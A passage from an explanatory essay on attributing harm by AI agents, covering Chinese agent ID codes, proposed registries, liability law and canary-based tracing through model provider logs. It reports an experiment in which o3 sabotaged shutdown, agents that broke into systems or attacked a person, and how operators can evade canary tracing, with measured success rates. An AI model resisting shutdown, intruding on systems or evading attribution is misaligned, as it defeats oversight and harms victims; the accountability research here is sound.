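Two other Chinese proposals to the IETF, neither part of the national standard, show some of what designers have considered. *Agent Identity Managenment* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Huawei proposal that has since expired, covers the registration process and the structure of identifiers. *ACPs Architecture* (2026) defines a globally unique "Agent Identity Code" for agents whose providers have registered them.

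Humanoid robots have a separate 29-digit code that is easier to inspect. Anyone who scans it with a phone can see the robot's manufacturer, model and production date, according to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026). A person knocked over by a robot could learn from the code who built it, but whoever sent it into the street might be a customer of the manufacturer, whom the code doesn't identify. An agent code that led only to a developer would likewise fail to identify the person using the agent.

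The code probably covers PriceHelper as a whole, because a provider can't realistically verify an application for every short-lived copy or sub-agent. If so, the firm would need its own records to find the copy that overloaded the shop.

### Guidance now, perhaps a requirement later

The letters in the standard's name show that the codes are not compulsory. A plain GB (*guobiao*, or "national standard") is mandatory, while GB/T marks a recommended standard and GB/Z a guidance document. Some press coverage made the codes sound compulsory. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, wrote of a unified identity framework for "all AI agents".

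Officials confirmed this at the press conference on 26 June, the financial newspaper Securities Times (证券时报) reported in *智能体互联“国标”发布 将统一身份认证、全程追溯*. Zhu Meina, a deputy director at the market regulator, said that publishing the standard as guidance would accommodate several technical approaches and leave room for trial and error. The ministry writes that agents "shall" authenticate each other before they interact, but because the standard is guidance, this requirement applies only to companies that choose to follow it.

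The identity codes may become compulsory, though. Zhu said that the regulator would make the standards for them mandatory "in due course", but gave no date. According to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, the regulator first wants organisations to test the codes and provide enough feedback. The report warns European companies that every agent operating in China may soon need a code.

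On 8 May, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued a policy document that also covers registration. It did so with the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes the document as implementation guidelines. The document's wording on registration is cautious, according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*: officials are to "explore" creating registration platforms that manage agents' identities and help people find agents. The platforms would also support queries about an agent's developer, deployment, interface protocols and compliance certificates.

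This passage does not require anyone to register. It also does not specify whether the public, other registered companies or only officials may make the queries. It mentions developers, who may not be the operators responsible for what an agent does.

The document is firmer about sensitive sectors and key industries. The internet regulator and the regulators for each of these sectors must decide where companies may use agents, and apply measures such as filing (submitting details of a product to a regulator), testing and product recalls. The document ties these measures to existing laws, regulations and security standards, which contain a company's actual duties. For everyday entertainment and office work, it relies on companies to assess their own compliance and report information, and on platforms to police the agents they carry.

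Geopolitechs expects agents for medical diagnosis, financial risk control or government approvals to face far stricter rules than an office assistant. PriceHelper would probably be treated like the office assistant, even though an agent with a harmless purpose can still harm outsiders, as happened to the lens shop that Saturday. Lighter rules are reasonable if the worst an agent can do is miss a discount.

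### Who issues the codes and who has them

The first codes were issued in July at a meeting in Beijing. 蔡 (2026), in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, relays a report by state broadcaster CCTV that more than 2,000 agents in key industries had received them. The report names neither the recipients nor the body that issued the codes. The industry ministry refers to registration providers in the plural, but its explanation names none.

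In October the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, began trial operation of its own identity network for agents, according to 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*. The network uses centres in Beijing, Xiamen and elsewhere to register identifiers, check identities and look up agents' addresses. Companies, universities and individual developers can apply to join. CAICT's announcement does not connect these identifiers with the codes in GB/Z 185.

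The two-agency system that He and colleagues describe is a third scheme. If all three stay separate, one agent could have three numbers, and anyone it harmed would have to work out which body to ask.

Many large organisations have joined the wider project. Fan Bin, an official at the industry ministry, said in June that more than 50 companies were testing the standard and more than 100 had joined a joint initiative to develop agent protocols. In December 2025, Huawei, China Telecom, Tsinghua University and Inspur's enterprise software arm were among the first organisations approved to test the interconnection protocol, according to 马 in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*. Those tests began months before the first codes, so they don't show that any of these organisations' agents carry one. The figure of 2,000 is better evidence of how far the codes have spread, but it is small for a country where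 agents already work in factories, government offices and transport.

### The case for one register

The codes' uniqueness, which officials stress, doesn't require a central register. If a billion agents each picked a random number of 128 binary digits, the chance that any two would match would be less than one in a hundred billion billion. It is harder to detect that one firm has many numbers, and a register makes this possible. If the register's operator has verified a firm's legal identity, it can connect a new application with old complaints and refuse it, whereas a firm that uses Web Bot Auth can escape its record by changing its web address.

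Revocation is also simpler. If someone steals PriceHelper's credentials, the firm can report the theft to one provider, and every agent that checks with the provider will learn of it. Web Bot Auth has no comparable way to warn websites about a stolen key.

A state register also gives people who have been harmed one place to ask. The lens shop's owner doesn't know whether to start with the cloud company, the model provider or the police. But a register would have helped Hugging Face only if OpenAI had registered agents it never meant to let onto other people's systems.

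Chinese officials make a mostly economic case for the codes. Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the institute that led the drafting, told reporters that common rules would turn closed systems into a network and let small companies take part without building a separate connection for every partner. This could indirectly help tracing, because a firm that registers to win business, and would lose it if the provider revoked its code, has a reason to keep its record accurate. Most proposals for agent IDs don't offer this incentive.

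The register also fits a view of AI risk that Geopolitechs finds common among Chinese experts. They think people can contain agents by setting hard limits on computing power, credit and access, and by shutting systems down, so they consider some Western fears of losing control exaggerated. A revocable code is one such limit. But revoking it restrains an agent only where others then refuse to deal with that agent, so it wouldn't stop an agent from breaking into systems, as OpenAI's did.

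### The case against it

The privacy objection to agent IDs is more serious when the state controls the register. Dividing the records between two agencies, as in the system that He and colleagues describe, does not remove the privacy risk.

The power to revoke codes is a further danger. The May document says that agents' behaviour should conform to "mainstream societal values" as well as the law. It doesn't link this to registration, and an agent can operate without a code as long as the codes are voluntary. If they become mandatory, officials could stop an agent from operating by revoking its code, and might do so because of the opinions it helped its users publish. Courts or an independent appeals body would have to prevent this.

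A single register can also go down or be compromised. The harm from an outage depends on how agents check credentials. If they ask the register before every contact, a revocation takes effect at once, but no agent can start work with another while the register is down. If they instead accept credentials that are valid for a day, a short outage does little harm, but an agent whose code the provider has just revoked could continue for up to a day and, at 200 requests a second, make more than 17 million requests. With credentials valid for an hour, it could make up to 720,000. Having several providers under one hierarchy would limit the damage from an outage at any one of them, and the ministry's use of the plural suggests that China may be planning this.

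Agents cross borders more easily than goods do, but China can't make a firm in Canada register unless the firm wants to do business in China. SESEC therefore treats the codes as a question of market access, and expects China to propose its protocols to international standards bodies. The organisers of the July meeting had already published an English translation of the standard, and planned to add Russian and Arabic versions and promote it with partners in Southeast Asia.

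Geopolitechs warns that China and the United States could develop incompatible systems for agents, creating a split like the one politics has begun to create in the internet. It says the two countries will need at least some common rules on logs, traceability and permissions. They could keep separate registers and still trace agents across borders if each agreed to answer the other's enquiries. That would require considerable trust, because an enquiry about whose agent overloaded a shop's website looks much like an enquiry meant to identify a dissident.

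Frequent changes to agents make a register harder to keep accurate, though a new model matters less here than for a safety certificate. The record becomes wrong if the firm sells PriceHelper to another company, or closes and leaves a copy running on a rented server. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology includes updates in a code's life cycle, but somebody has to report each change. A provider could require firms to confirm their details every few months and suspend those that don't reply. This would remove abandoned records but also disrupt firms that had only missed an email.

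### What the shop's owner would learn

Even if the firm has registered PriceHelper, the shop's log may contain only "PriceHelper/2.1" and no identity code. Under the standard, agents authenticate each other before they interact, but the shop has only an ordinary website, which PriceHelper reads as a browser would.

Suppose the firm did attach the code and a signature to each request, and the shop's server checked them. The owner would know that one registered agent had sent all 200 requests a second, provided the 40 sub-agents used its code. The owner could block the code and report it to the registration provider, which could contact the firm or suspend PriceHelper. Anyone who checked the code's status would then see the suspension, but the software could keep running on the firm's rented computers.

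Whether the owner would learn the firm's name depends on the lookup service that the May document only proposes to explore. If that service opens to the public and shows an agent's developer, the owner will find the right company, because the price-alert firm both built PriceHelper and runs it. A search for an agent like MJ Rathbun could instead lead to the developer of OpenClaw, who had no control over how the operator used it.

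If PriceHelper is not registered, the owner has only the original log. As long as registration is voluntary, the owner can infer as little from a missing code as from a missing signature. Mandatory registration would give Chinese shops good grounds to turn away agents without codes, but only if the shops could recognise them as agents. If PriceHelper passed for an ordinary browser, the owner would still have to ask the cloud company who had rented the computer.

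## Registering agents as companies and domain names are registered

China is building new registers for AI agents, but two older kinds of register already link a name to someone responsible for it. Governments keep registers of companies, and the firms that sell domain names keep records of their customers. Several proposals from 2026 would use or copy these registers to make agents traceable.

### An intruder called Claude

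Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone in 2030 letting an AI assistant speed up their home internet connection. The assistant, a future version of Anthropic's Claude, starts 17 copies of itself. It also consults a service built on an OpenAI model and works with small open-source agents that examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI tells the household that its connection has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. According to the logs, an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections. Nobody admits to running it, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

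The log contains only a model's name, which the agent could have made up. Anthropic is unlikely to have ordered the intrusion. The agent may have been working for the homeowner or for a network-mapping service, or a criminal's agents may have tricked it. The owner of the lens shop needs a link between the AI's action and the human or company behind it. Arbel and colleagues call this link "thin identity", which is much the same as attribution. They warn that even honest users have a reason to keep it weak, because anyone who runs an agent risks having to pay for what it does.

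"Thick identity" concerns the AI itself, namely which running processes count as one agent and whether it is still the same agent a month later. Arbel and colleagues group processes by their goals, so two copies of a model are one agent only if they pursue the same coherent set of goals.

They want to know this because they think the law will have to penalise AI agents as well as the people behind them. An operator may be bankrupt or abroad, or may have taken every reasonable precaution. Their example is a pair of twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes won't stop Betty. But if the twins share one aim and don't mind which of them achieves it, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and only punishing both will work.

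It is much harder to tell how AI systems share goals. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown of "the machine" rather than "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that no other copy of them existed. These results suggest that some models treat their copies as part of themselves, but the change in wording affected only o3, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents in general.

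### A company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, which many US states do not require of the owners of a limited liability company.

If the price-alert firm set up an A-corp for PriceHelper, a public registry would list the A-corp's number, owners and public key. An AI manager would hold the secret key and use it to issue tokens, which are signed permissions for particular actions. Each of the 40 sub-agents might get a token that allows it only to read web pages, while another agent's token might allow purchases of up to £100. A website could check a token against the registry in a fraction of a second. After the overload, an investigator could trace the token to the manager's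 key, then to the A-corp and its owners.

Every action signed with the A-corp's credentials would legally count as the A-corp's own. An ordinary employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was acting outside the job, but an A-corp could not avoid it by showing that a sub-agent had disobeyed instructions. The shop's owner would therefore not need to know which of the 40 sub-agents had caused the damage.

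The paper is less clear about who could see the owners' names. It compares changes of ownership to land sales, which appear in public records, but it also compares the credential to a credit card, whose issuing bank knows the cardholder's name and discloses it only under legal process.

Arbel and colleagues use financial incentives to solve the problem of thick identity. An agent needs computing power to pursue any goal, and a fine would leave the A-corp with less money to spend on it. The AI manager would therefore give broad powers only to agents that share its goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their money and close. The law could then treat each surviving A-corp as one agent without examining what was running inside it.

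This part of the proposal depends on untested predictions. The paper links to an online simulation in which language models change their choices as legal penalties change. But a model may respond to a penalty it is told about and not to the risk of a lawsuit months later. Competition would eliminate A-corps that lose money, but those may not be the ones that harm outsiders.

Pearson adds in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that an A-corp's penalties may not reach whatever made the decision, because they fall on a company, while the decision comes from a model, some software and the information in front of it at that moment. An agent could leave its credentials unused to avoid being traced, spread its business over many companies, or leak its key so that a signature no longer showed who had acted. Pearson also worries that fines would teach agents to treat harm as something they can pay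 for.

Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration will not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and some businesses prefer not to know who their customers are. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents to register and businesses to check the credentials of agents they deal with. Businesses that don't check might share liability for harm the agents cause. That would be hard on the lens shop, which could not tell that PriceHelper was an agent. The paper also suggests a lighter version for areas such as finance and health care, but it would probably not cover PriceHelper.

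Politicians disagree about whether to give AI any legal form. A July 2026 article in Fortune supports a Delaware proposal for an "artificial intelligence company", which would give claimants a specific entity to seek damages from. According to Pearson, President Milei of Argentina has proposed letting agents own and manage companies, while legislators in several US states have introduced bills to bar AI from legal personhood.

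### Werbach's three tiers

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, also borrows from company law, but lets operators choose how far to register.

| Tier | What it requires | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Registering the agent | A unique identifier that makes the agent visible to the legal system |
| Standard | Registering it with a defined set of attributes | A recognised legal status and legal protections |
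| Full | A surety bond and a contract for resolving disputes | Money for claims and an agreed way to settle them |

A surety bond guarantees that money will be available if the party that posts it fails to meet its obligations. Werbach would administer the bond through a smart contract, a blockchain program that carries out an agreement automatically. The dispute contract would be "Ricardian", meaning that both people and software can read it.

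Operators would register mainly to get limited liability. If an ordinary limited company owes more than it owns, its creditors usually cannot take the shareholders' homes or savings. In return for this protection, the company has to appear in a public register. Werbach proposes a similar exchange for operators of agents.

It would be worthwhile for a careful private person who runs an agent and could otherwise lose everything after one expensive mistake. The price-alert firm would gain less if it is already a limited company, though it might want to protect the rest of its business from PriceHelper's debts. An operator who expects to remain anonymous would gain almost nothing, because anyone who wanted to sue would be unable to find them.

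Werbach also expects the registry to make insurance possible. An insurer could look up an agent's history and set a price, and the prospect of affordable cover would bring in more operators. Werbach thinks this cycle could sustain itself without a government mandate, but Arbel and colleagues disagree. The cycle could work where a bank or a business customer refuses to deal with uninsured agents. The lens shop doesn't screen its visitors like this, so Arbel and colleagues have the better argument there.

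### Companies with nothing in them

With limited liability, an operator could put a risky agent into a company that owns nothing, and a victim who traced the agent to that company would find no money to recover.

An empty company also has little reason to be careful. Suppose a speed limit on PriceHelper would cost £2,000 a year in lost customers and prevent a 10% yearly chance of £50,000 in damage to websites. The expected damage is £5,000 a year, so a firm that had to pay for all of it would set the limit. A separate company with only £10,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected loss without the limit is £1,000 a year, and it would save money by leaving PriceHelper unrestricted. The limit would be worthwhile for the company only if it had more than £20,000 to lose. Pearson credits the economist Steven Shavell with formalising this "judgment-proof problem".

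Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already "pierce the veil", making a company's owners pay personally. Courts may do this if the company has too little money for the risks it takes, if its owners mix its money with theirs, or if it exists to hide fraud. Owners who order harmful conduct, or who negligently create a dangerous agent, are liable in any case. Arbel and colleagues urge courts to be strict because new companies will be so easy to start, and would accept making owners' liability unlimited if this fails.

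These rules are sensible for large losses, but piercing the veil takes a lawsuit, and few shopkeepers would sue over one Saturday's losses. Werbach also relies on veil-piercing, but the surety bond is a simpler remedy because the money is there before anything goes wrong. However, only the full tier requires a bond, and operators can choose a lower tier.

A bond can also be too small. If PriceHelper overloads 12 shops that each lose £4,000, a £10,000 bond would pay each about £833. Pearson warns that very high capital requirements would drive agents elsewhere, and considers compulsory insurance instead, just as we don't expect drivers to keep enough cash for a five-car pile-up. But an insurer needs to know an agent's past claims, and an agent that can drop its legal identity after a claim can start again with a clean record.

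### A record beside the domain name

A domain name is usually cheaper to register than a company. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's directory, which converts names such as lens-shop.example into network addresses. Ihsanullah (2026), in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*, proposes adding a short text record for each agent. PriceHelper's might look roughly like this:

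```
_dnsid.pricehelper.example  TXT
  v=DNSid1; gi=price-alerts.example;
  ku=https://...; ek=https://...; su=https://...;
  lr=...; sg=k3Zt9...
```

The "gi" entry gives the domain of the party responsible for the agent, here the price-alert firm. The "ku" and "ek" entries lead to two public keys, one for the agent and one for the firm. The "su" entry leads to the agent's current status, so a website can check whether the firm has revoked the agent. The "lr" entry points to a log of the agent's history, and "sg" is the firm's signature on the record.

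DNSid's main advance on Web Bot Auth is its log, which records when a firm issued, revoked or retired an agent's identity and when the agent's keys changed. Nobody can alter earlier entries unnoticed. A key directory shows only who controls a domain today, and the price-alert firm might sell its domain before the shop's owner complains. With the log, an investigator could still establish which party was responsible on that Saturday. The agent's key must also sign the first entry, so a firm can't list someone else's agent as its own.

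DNSid does not check who the firm is. It relies on the records of the registrar, the business that sold the domain, and Ihsanullah leaves the owner's "real-world legitimacy" outside the scheme. For many common domain endings, registrars have to confirm only that a customer's email address or telephone number works. Someone could pass this check with a free email account and an invented name.

The registrar's records may not be public. Ihsanullah notes that finding the owner may require the registrar's help or legal process, and presents this as protection for privacy. When a platform runs agents for its users, DNSid identifies only the platform, so a victim depends on the platform's records to find the user.

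Ihsanullah works for Identity Digital, which sells domain services. In its launch statement, the company says it operates the world's largest portfolio of top-level domains (the endings of web addresses) and calls DNSid "neutral" (Identity Digital, 2026). Ihsanullah writes that the scheme's governance and privacy are strongest when each agent has its own domain. This is reasonable, since websites can easily connect agents that share a domain, but a firm with 1,000 agents would have to buy 1,000 domains to follow the advice. The draft also lets a firm put all its agents under a domain it already owns.

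Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, advises the DNSid project, according to Domain Name Wire (2026). GoDaddy, another domain company, also promotes using DNS to identify agents. But the DNSid proposal is an individual draft without the IETF's endorsement, and it expires on 31 December 2026. Slides from a June ITU workshop list several competing proposals that also use DNS.

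Other designers would keep identifiers on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can secretly rewrite. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes that each agent derive an identifier from its own public key, and that a time-limited delegation tie its actions to a responsible human. No central registrar has to approve the identifier, which suits agents that exist for only a few seconds but also lets one person create thousands of identifiers at almost no cost. A ledger can record a false name, so somebody still has to verify the human's identity. Werbach would also use a blockchain for the registry, but Arbel and colleagues prefer ordinary software because blockchains were designed to work anonymously and without governments.

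### What the law does with a name

Once a registry has identified a party, the victim still has to show that this party should pay. In negligence law, an operator is liable if its failure to take reasonable care caused foreseeable harm. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that an operator cannot defend itself by saying nobody could have predicted what its agent did, because only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable and published incidents have already shown operators what agents can do. The price-alert firm would find it hard to claim that nobody could foresee an automated page-reader overloading a small website. The shop would find it harder to overcome the courts' reluctance to compensate lost sales.

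Courts have been unsympathetic to companies that blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026, although Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves. Both cases concerned false information from a known company, so they don't settle how courts will treat an agent that acts against its operator's wishes.

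Agency law, which governs people who act for others, could help with that. An employer generally pays for harm that employees cause while doing their jobs, even if the employer was careful. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) considers agency law and the economic theory behind it a robust framework for AI agents. *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee) notes that many others are sceptical. One difficulty is that an employer can escape liability when an employee does something unconnected with the job, and it is unclear where the job of an AI agent with a vague instruction ends.

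Desai and Riedl (2026) prefer to start with engineering rather than rules made for people. They argue that existing software design already restrains AI agents, arguably better than the law restrains human agents. An AI agent often has to request a service from another computer, which can reject the request. The lens shop could follow this advice by limiting requests, but that wouldn't recover the money lost on Saturday.

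Victims can also sue under product liability law, which doesn't require them to prove carelessness if a product was defective. The EU's new directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, so a developer can't easily blame changes that its own design allowed. The directive doesn't cover a shop's lost sales, so it would help an injured customer more than the shop's owner.

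Some lawyers want to go further and make whoever deploys an agent strictly liable, which means liable without proof of fault. Blycha and colleagues regard this as an open question. They warn that strict liability would discourage people from using agents unless operators also had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. Partly for this reason, they propose a registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company.

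### Developers and agents without owners

Much of the commentary from late 2026 is about the companies that develop AI. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

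A victim who sues a developer has to connect the harm to something the developer did wrong, even though another company, the operator, may have written the instructions and chosen the tools. A developer can fairly object to paying for every operator's mistake. That objection is weaker when the model fails to follow clear instructions, since the operator could do little to prevent that.

Blycha and colleagues describe a case that may clarify a developer's duties. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. OpenAI was running the agents involved itself, so the case may clarify less about the duties of developers whose customers cause the harm.

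Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe. This makes the gaps matter more, because victims need to find someone to sue. Experts told reporters that US law may not cover rogue agents, and members of Congress were drafting bills in October.

Pearson calls an agent "untethered" if there is no workable way to trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. This can happen because someone released the agent on purpose, or because its operator has died or lives in a country, such as North Korea, that foreign courts can't reach. A-corps do not solve this problem, because each needs a human owner on record.

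Pearson explores whether untethered agents could hold money of their own, which courts could then seize. Maritime law offers a precedent, since a court can arrest and sell a ship to pay its debts even when the owner is unknown. But an untethered agent would need money before it could register, so it would already have earned some outside the system. It would then have to consider registration worthwhile.

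Registration could become hard to avoid if companies that rent out computing power refused to run unregistered agents, as ports can turn away a ship without a flag. An agent on privately owned hardware, or one with stolen credentials, could still evade the requirement. Pearson concedes that the system would mostly catch agents that were inclined to obey the law anyway. That is a serious limitation, but the system would still cover careless agents such as PriceHelper, whose operator never meant to harm anyone.

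### A claim for one Saturday

Suppose the lens shop lost £600 in sales, and PriceHelper had signed its requests with registered credentials. An A-corp number would lead to a company and, at least through legal process, to its owners. A DNSid record would lead to the price-alert firm's domain, and the shop's owner could write to the firm through its website. If the firm hid its details, the shop's owner would have to persuade the registrar or a court to reveal them, which could cost more than £600.

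Werbach's full registration would suit such a small claim best, because an owner who won through the dispute procedure could collect from the bond without suing anyone. The rules of that procedure would determine whether the shop had a right to the money, since the shop had never signed a contract with the firm.

None of these registries currently requires the firm to take part. But the firm has to pay for a model to run PriceHelper, so the model provider has an account for the firm even if the firm hasn't registered anywhere else.

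## Finding an unmarked agent through its model provider's logs

The provider that holds the price-alert firm's account sees only the text going into and out of its model, so it doesn't know that the firm's agent has overloaded anyone. Thousands of other customers may be sending it text from web pages at the same time. The owner of the lens shop sees the page requests but not the account behind them. Chocron and colleagues propose linking the requests to the account with a canary, a distinctive signal placed in content the agent will read. The provider can later search its logs for that signal.

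This method works even if the agent has no ID, signature or registration and its operator doesn't cooperate. A canary is in the text a model reads, and the provider's log connects that text to an account, whereas a watermark is in the text a model writes and leads only to the model.

Investigators can already trace an agent by combining platform records, payment records and court orders. But each case needs its own inquiry across several companies, like the one that connected OpenAI with Hugging Face. Chocron and colleagues expect agents to cause incidents faster than people can investigate them. In one of their examples, which is very close to the lens shop's case, a badly configured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service. That company can see the traffic but not whose account is behind it.

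### Four steps at the lens shop

The shop's owner could not ask a provider to search its logs. Requests have to come from an "authority", such as a police force, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure company. Suppose the company that filters the shop's web traffic takes this role:

1. The filtering company adds an invented stock number, LQ7-4T9X2, to the lens pages it sends to the visitor. It puts the number beside the price, where PriceHelper is likely to pass it on to its model.
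2. It records that the visitor fetched a page at 14:03:20. It then asks each participating model provider to search for the number between 14:02 and 14:05, which allows for delays and for clocks that disagree.
3. Each provider searches the text that its customers sent to its models in those three minutes. The filtering company sees nothing of the other customers' sessions.
4. A provider that finds the number also finds the session and the account. It can warn the firm, slow down or suspend the account, or pass the details to the authority if the law allows. If several sessions match, it ranks them.

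The short window keeps the search manageable because the provider has to check only the sessions active at that time.

An innocent shopper could also trigger a match. If someone asked an AI assistant to compare lenses that afternoon, the assistant might read the same page and send the stock number to its provider. The filtering company could prevent this by showing the number only to the addresses sending the flood, or by giving each address a different number.

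PriceHelper is easy to reach because it keeps returning to the same pages. Agents that answer messages or phone calls are also easy to reach. Other agents choose whom to contact, so the authority has to predict where they will go next. For example, an agent working through a company's staff list will probably write to the next employee on it. If the prediction is wrong, the authority loses time but doesn't accuse anyone, because a canary that no agent reads can't produce a match.

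The owner may not complain until Monday, after the agent has gone. Chocron and colleagues also count any sufficiently long piece of text as a canary if it is unique within the search window, so a provider could search Saturday's logs for a sentence from the shop's lens descriptions. This search would also find any shopper's assistant that had read the same page.

The method might also have led to the account behind MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. GitHub could have placed a canary in a comment that the agent was likely to read, and sent the same request to every large provider. Only the provider whose model read the comment would have found the canary in its logs, so GitHub might have needed several attempts with an operator who kept switching models.

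### Exact text and meaning

The stock number is an exact-text canary, which Chocron and colleagues call "lexical". Eight random letters and digits can form about 2.8 trillion codes, so an unrelated session is very unlikely to contain the same one. In the paper's tests, the search found every reference code the researchers had put into a conversation and every random code they had put into a web server's responses.

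Ordinary software can lose such a code before it reaches the model. Speech recognition may transcribe it wrongly, and an agent may drop it when shortening a page or summarising its own history to save space. When a language model condensed web pages first, the eight most durable codes each survived more than 60% of the time. Codes survived best in text that the agent needed for its task. If PriceHelper's software extracts only the price from each page, the stock number will never reach the provider.

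A meaning-based, or "semantic", canary is a property of the content, such as a caller's mood, a habit of speech, or the subject and layout of a web page. It can survive rewording, and the provider detects it with a classifier, a program trained to recognise that property.

Any one property, such as an angry caller, appears in many sessions, so the authority draws a secret set of *k* properties from a longer list and puts all of them into what the agent reads. The provider reports a session only if it detects at least *m* of the *k*. The list for conversations had 30 properties, which gives 142,506 possible sets of five.

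A higher *m* reduces false matches but makes the provider more likely to miss the right session. Suppose each of five properties occurs by chance in one session in ten, independently of the others. About one unrelated session in 100,000 would then contain all five, and about one in 117 would contain at least three. But if each planted signal has a 95% chance of reaching the provider in recognisable form, a provider that requires all five will find the right session only 77% of the time, compared with 99.9% if it requires at least three.

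### What the provider has to sort through

Chocron and colleagues tested meaning-based canaries on web pages, on chat conversations, and on exercises in which an agent tries to break into a deliberately vulnerable website. With five planted signals and nobody resisting, they got these results:

| Setting | Signals that must match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | False matches among 10,000 unmarked sessions |
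|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |

If 10,000 unrelated conversations are active in the window, a false-match rate of 1.5% will give the provider about 150 false matches and, most likely, the right one. A session picked at random from that list would be the right one less than 1% of the time. Ranking the matches helps only a little, because a matching session can score only three, four or five, so many will tie. The authority may also have to ask several providers. Ten providers with 10,000 active conversations each would produce about 1,500 false matches in total.

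A stricter rule shortens the list but misses more of the sessions it should find. When the provider required all five signals on web pages, false matches fell from 10.6% to 2.0%, but the share of marked pages it found also fell, from 96.9% to 86.3%. When six of nine planted signals had to match in conversations, the provider found 79% of the marked conversations, with a false-match rate of 0.2%, or 20 sessions in 10,000.

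The authority could also repeat the test with new signals and keep only the accounts that matched both times. If the errors were independent, the 150 false matches would fall to about two, and the right account would still be on the list 93% of the time. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because a company whose customers often complain in the same way could match both times.

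The provider's staff could also read the matching sessions. A model's replies often include instructions to open a particular page, so a reviewer could probably tell which session was collecting lens prices, but would have to look through about 150 innocent conversations. For an honest operator such as the price-alert firm, an exact stock number avoids nearly all of this trouble.

### When the operator resists

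A scammer who knows about canaries can alter the text an agent reads before that text reaches the provider. This destroys exact codes, so Chocron and colleagues use meaning-based canaries against such operators. They tested these canaries against one operator who reworded everything without knowing what signals to look for, and another who knew the full list of possible signals but not which ones the authority had chosen.

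| Setting, with five signals | No resistance | Operator doesn't know the list | Operator knows the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

The fall to 19.2% means the search missed about four in five marked conversations. This is a serious weakness, because scams and harassment happen in conversations. The rate fell less for web pages because they repeat their subject in headings, menus and text, while a short message may express a property only once.

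Planting more signals made tracing harder to resist. With nine in each conversation, the informed operator reduced recovery only from 100% to 84.7% in one test. The operator's agent also received worse information, because the altered messages were 2.1 times as long as the originals and had lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. A scam agent missing that much detail will have trouble keeping up a believable conversation.

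Resistance also lowered the agent's success rate in the hacking exercises. The agent solved 46% of them when nobody had planted signals. With six signals planted, it solved 39% if its operator did not resist and 17% if an informed operator did. With seven, the figures were 31% and 9%. Chocron and colleagues point out that they measured these losses at different settings from the five-signal results. The experiments therefore don't show how much the agent's performance fell when the operator reduced recovery to 19.2%.

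An operator could instead discard everything that might contain enough signals to produce a match. But because the operator doesn't know which signals are the secret ones, it would also discard a lot of ordinary material. In the tests, this included 84% of unmarked conversations, 46% of unmarked web pages and 43% of unmarked hacking sessions. Few scams would be worth running if the agent had to ignore most of its victims' replies.

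### How well the tests represent real agents

A small language model, with 7 billion parameters, wrote all 200,000 conversations, each 12 messages long. Real scam victims write less predictably and may exchange messages with an agent for weeks. The hacking agent also ran on a small model, with 9 billion parameters, and attempted only 15 exercises that the researchers had built themselves. A stronger model might cope better with altered content, which would make resistance easier.

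The 3.6% false-match rate for hacking comes from just 150 unmarked sessions, so it represents only five or six false matches. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones. Chocron and colleagues did not compare sessions of equal length, and they acknowledge that the classifier may have found the marked ones partly because they contained more text.

Longer sessions could make false matches more common in real logs. Unmarked hacking sessions already appeared to contain an average of 6.3 of the 28 listed properties. An agent that works all day reads far more than one in a short exercise, so its session may contain most of the listed properties by chance. A provider would need to measure false matches on its own traffic before acting on any result.

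### Who may ask for a search

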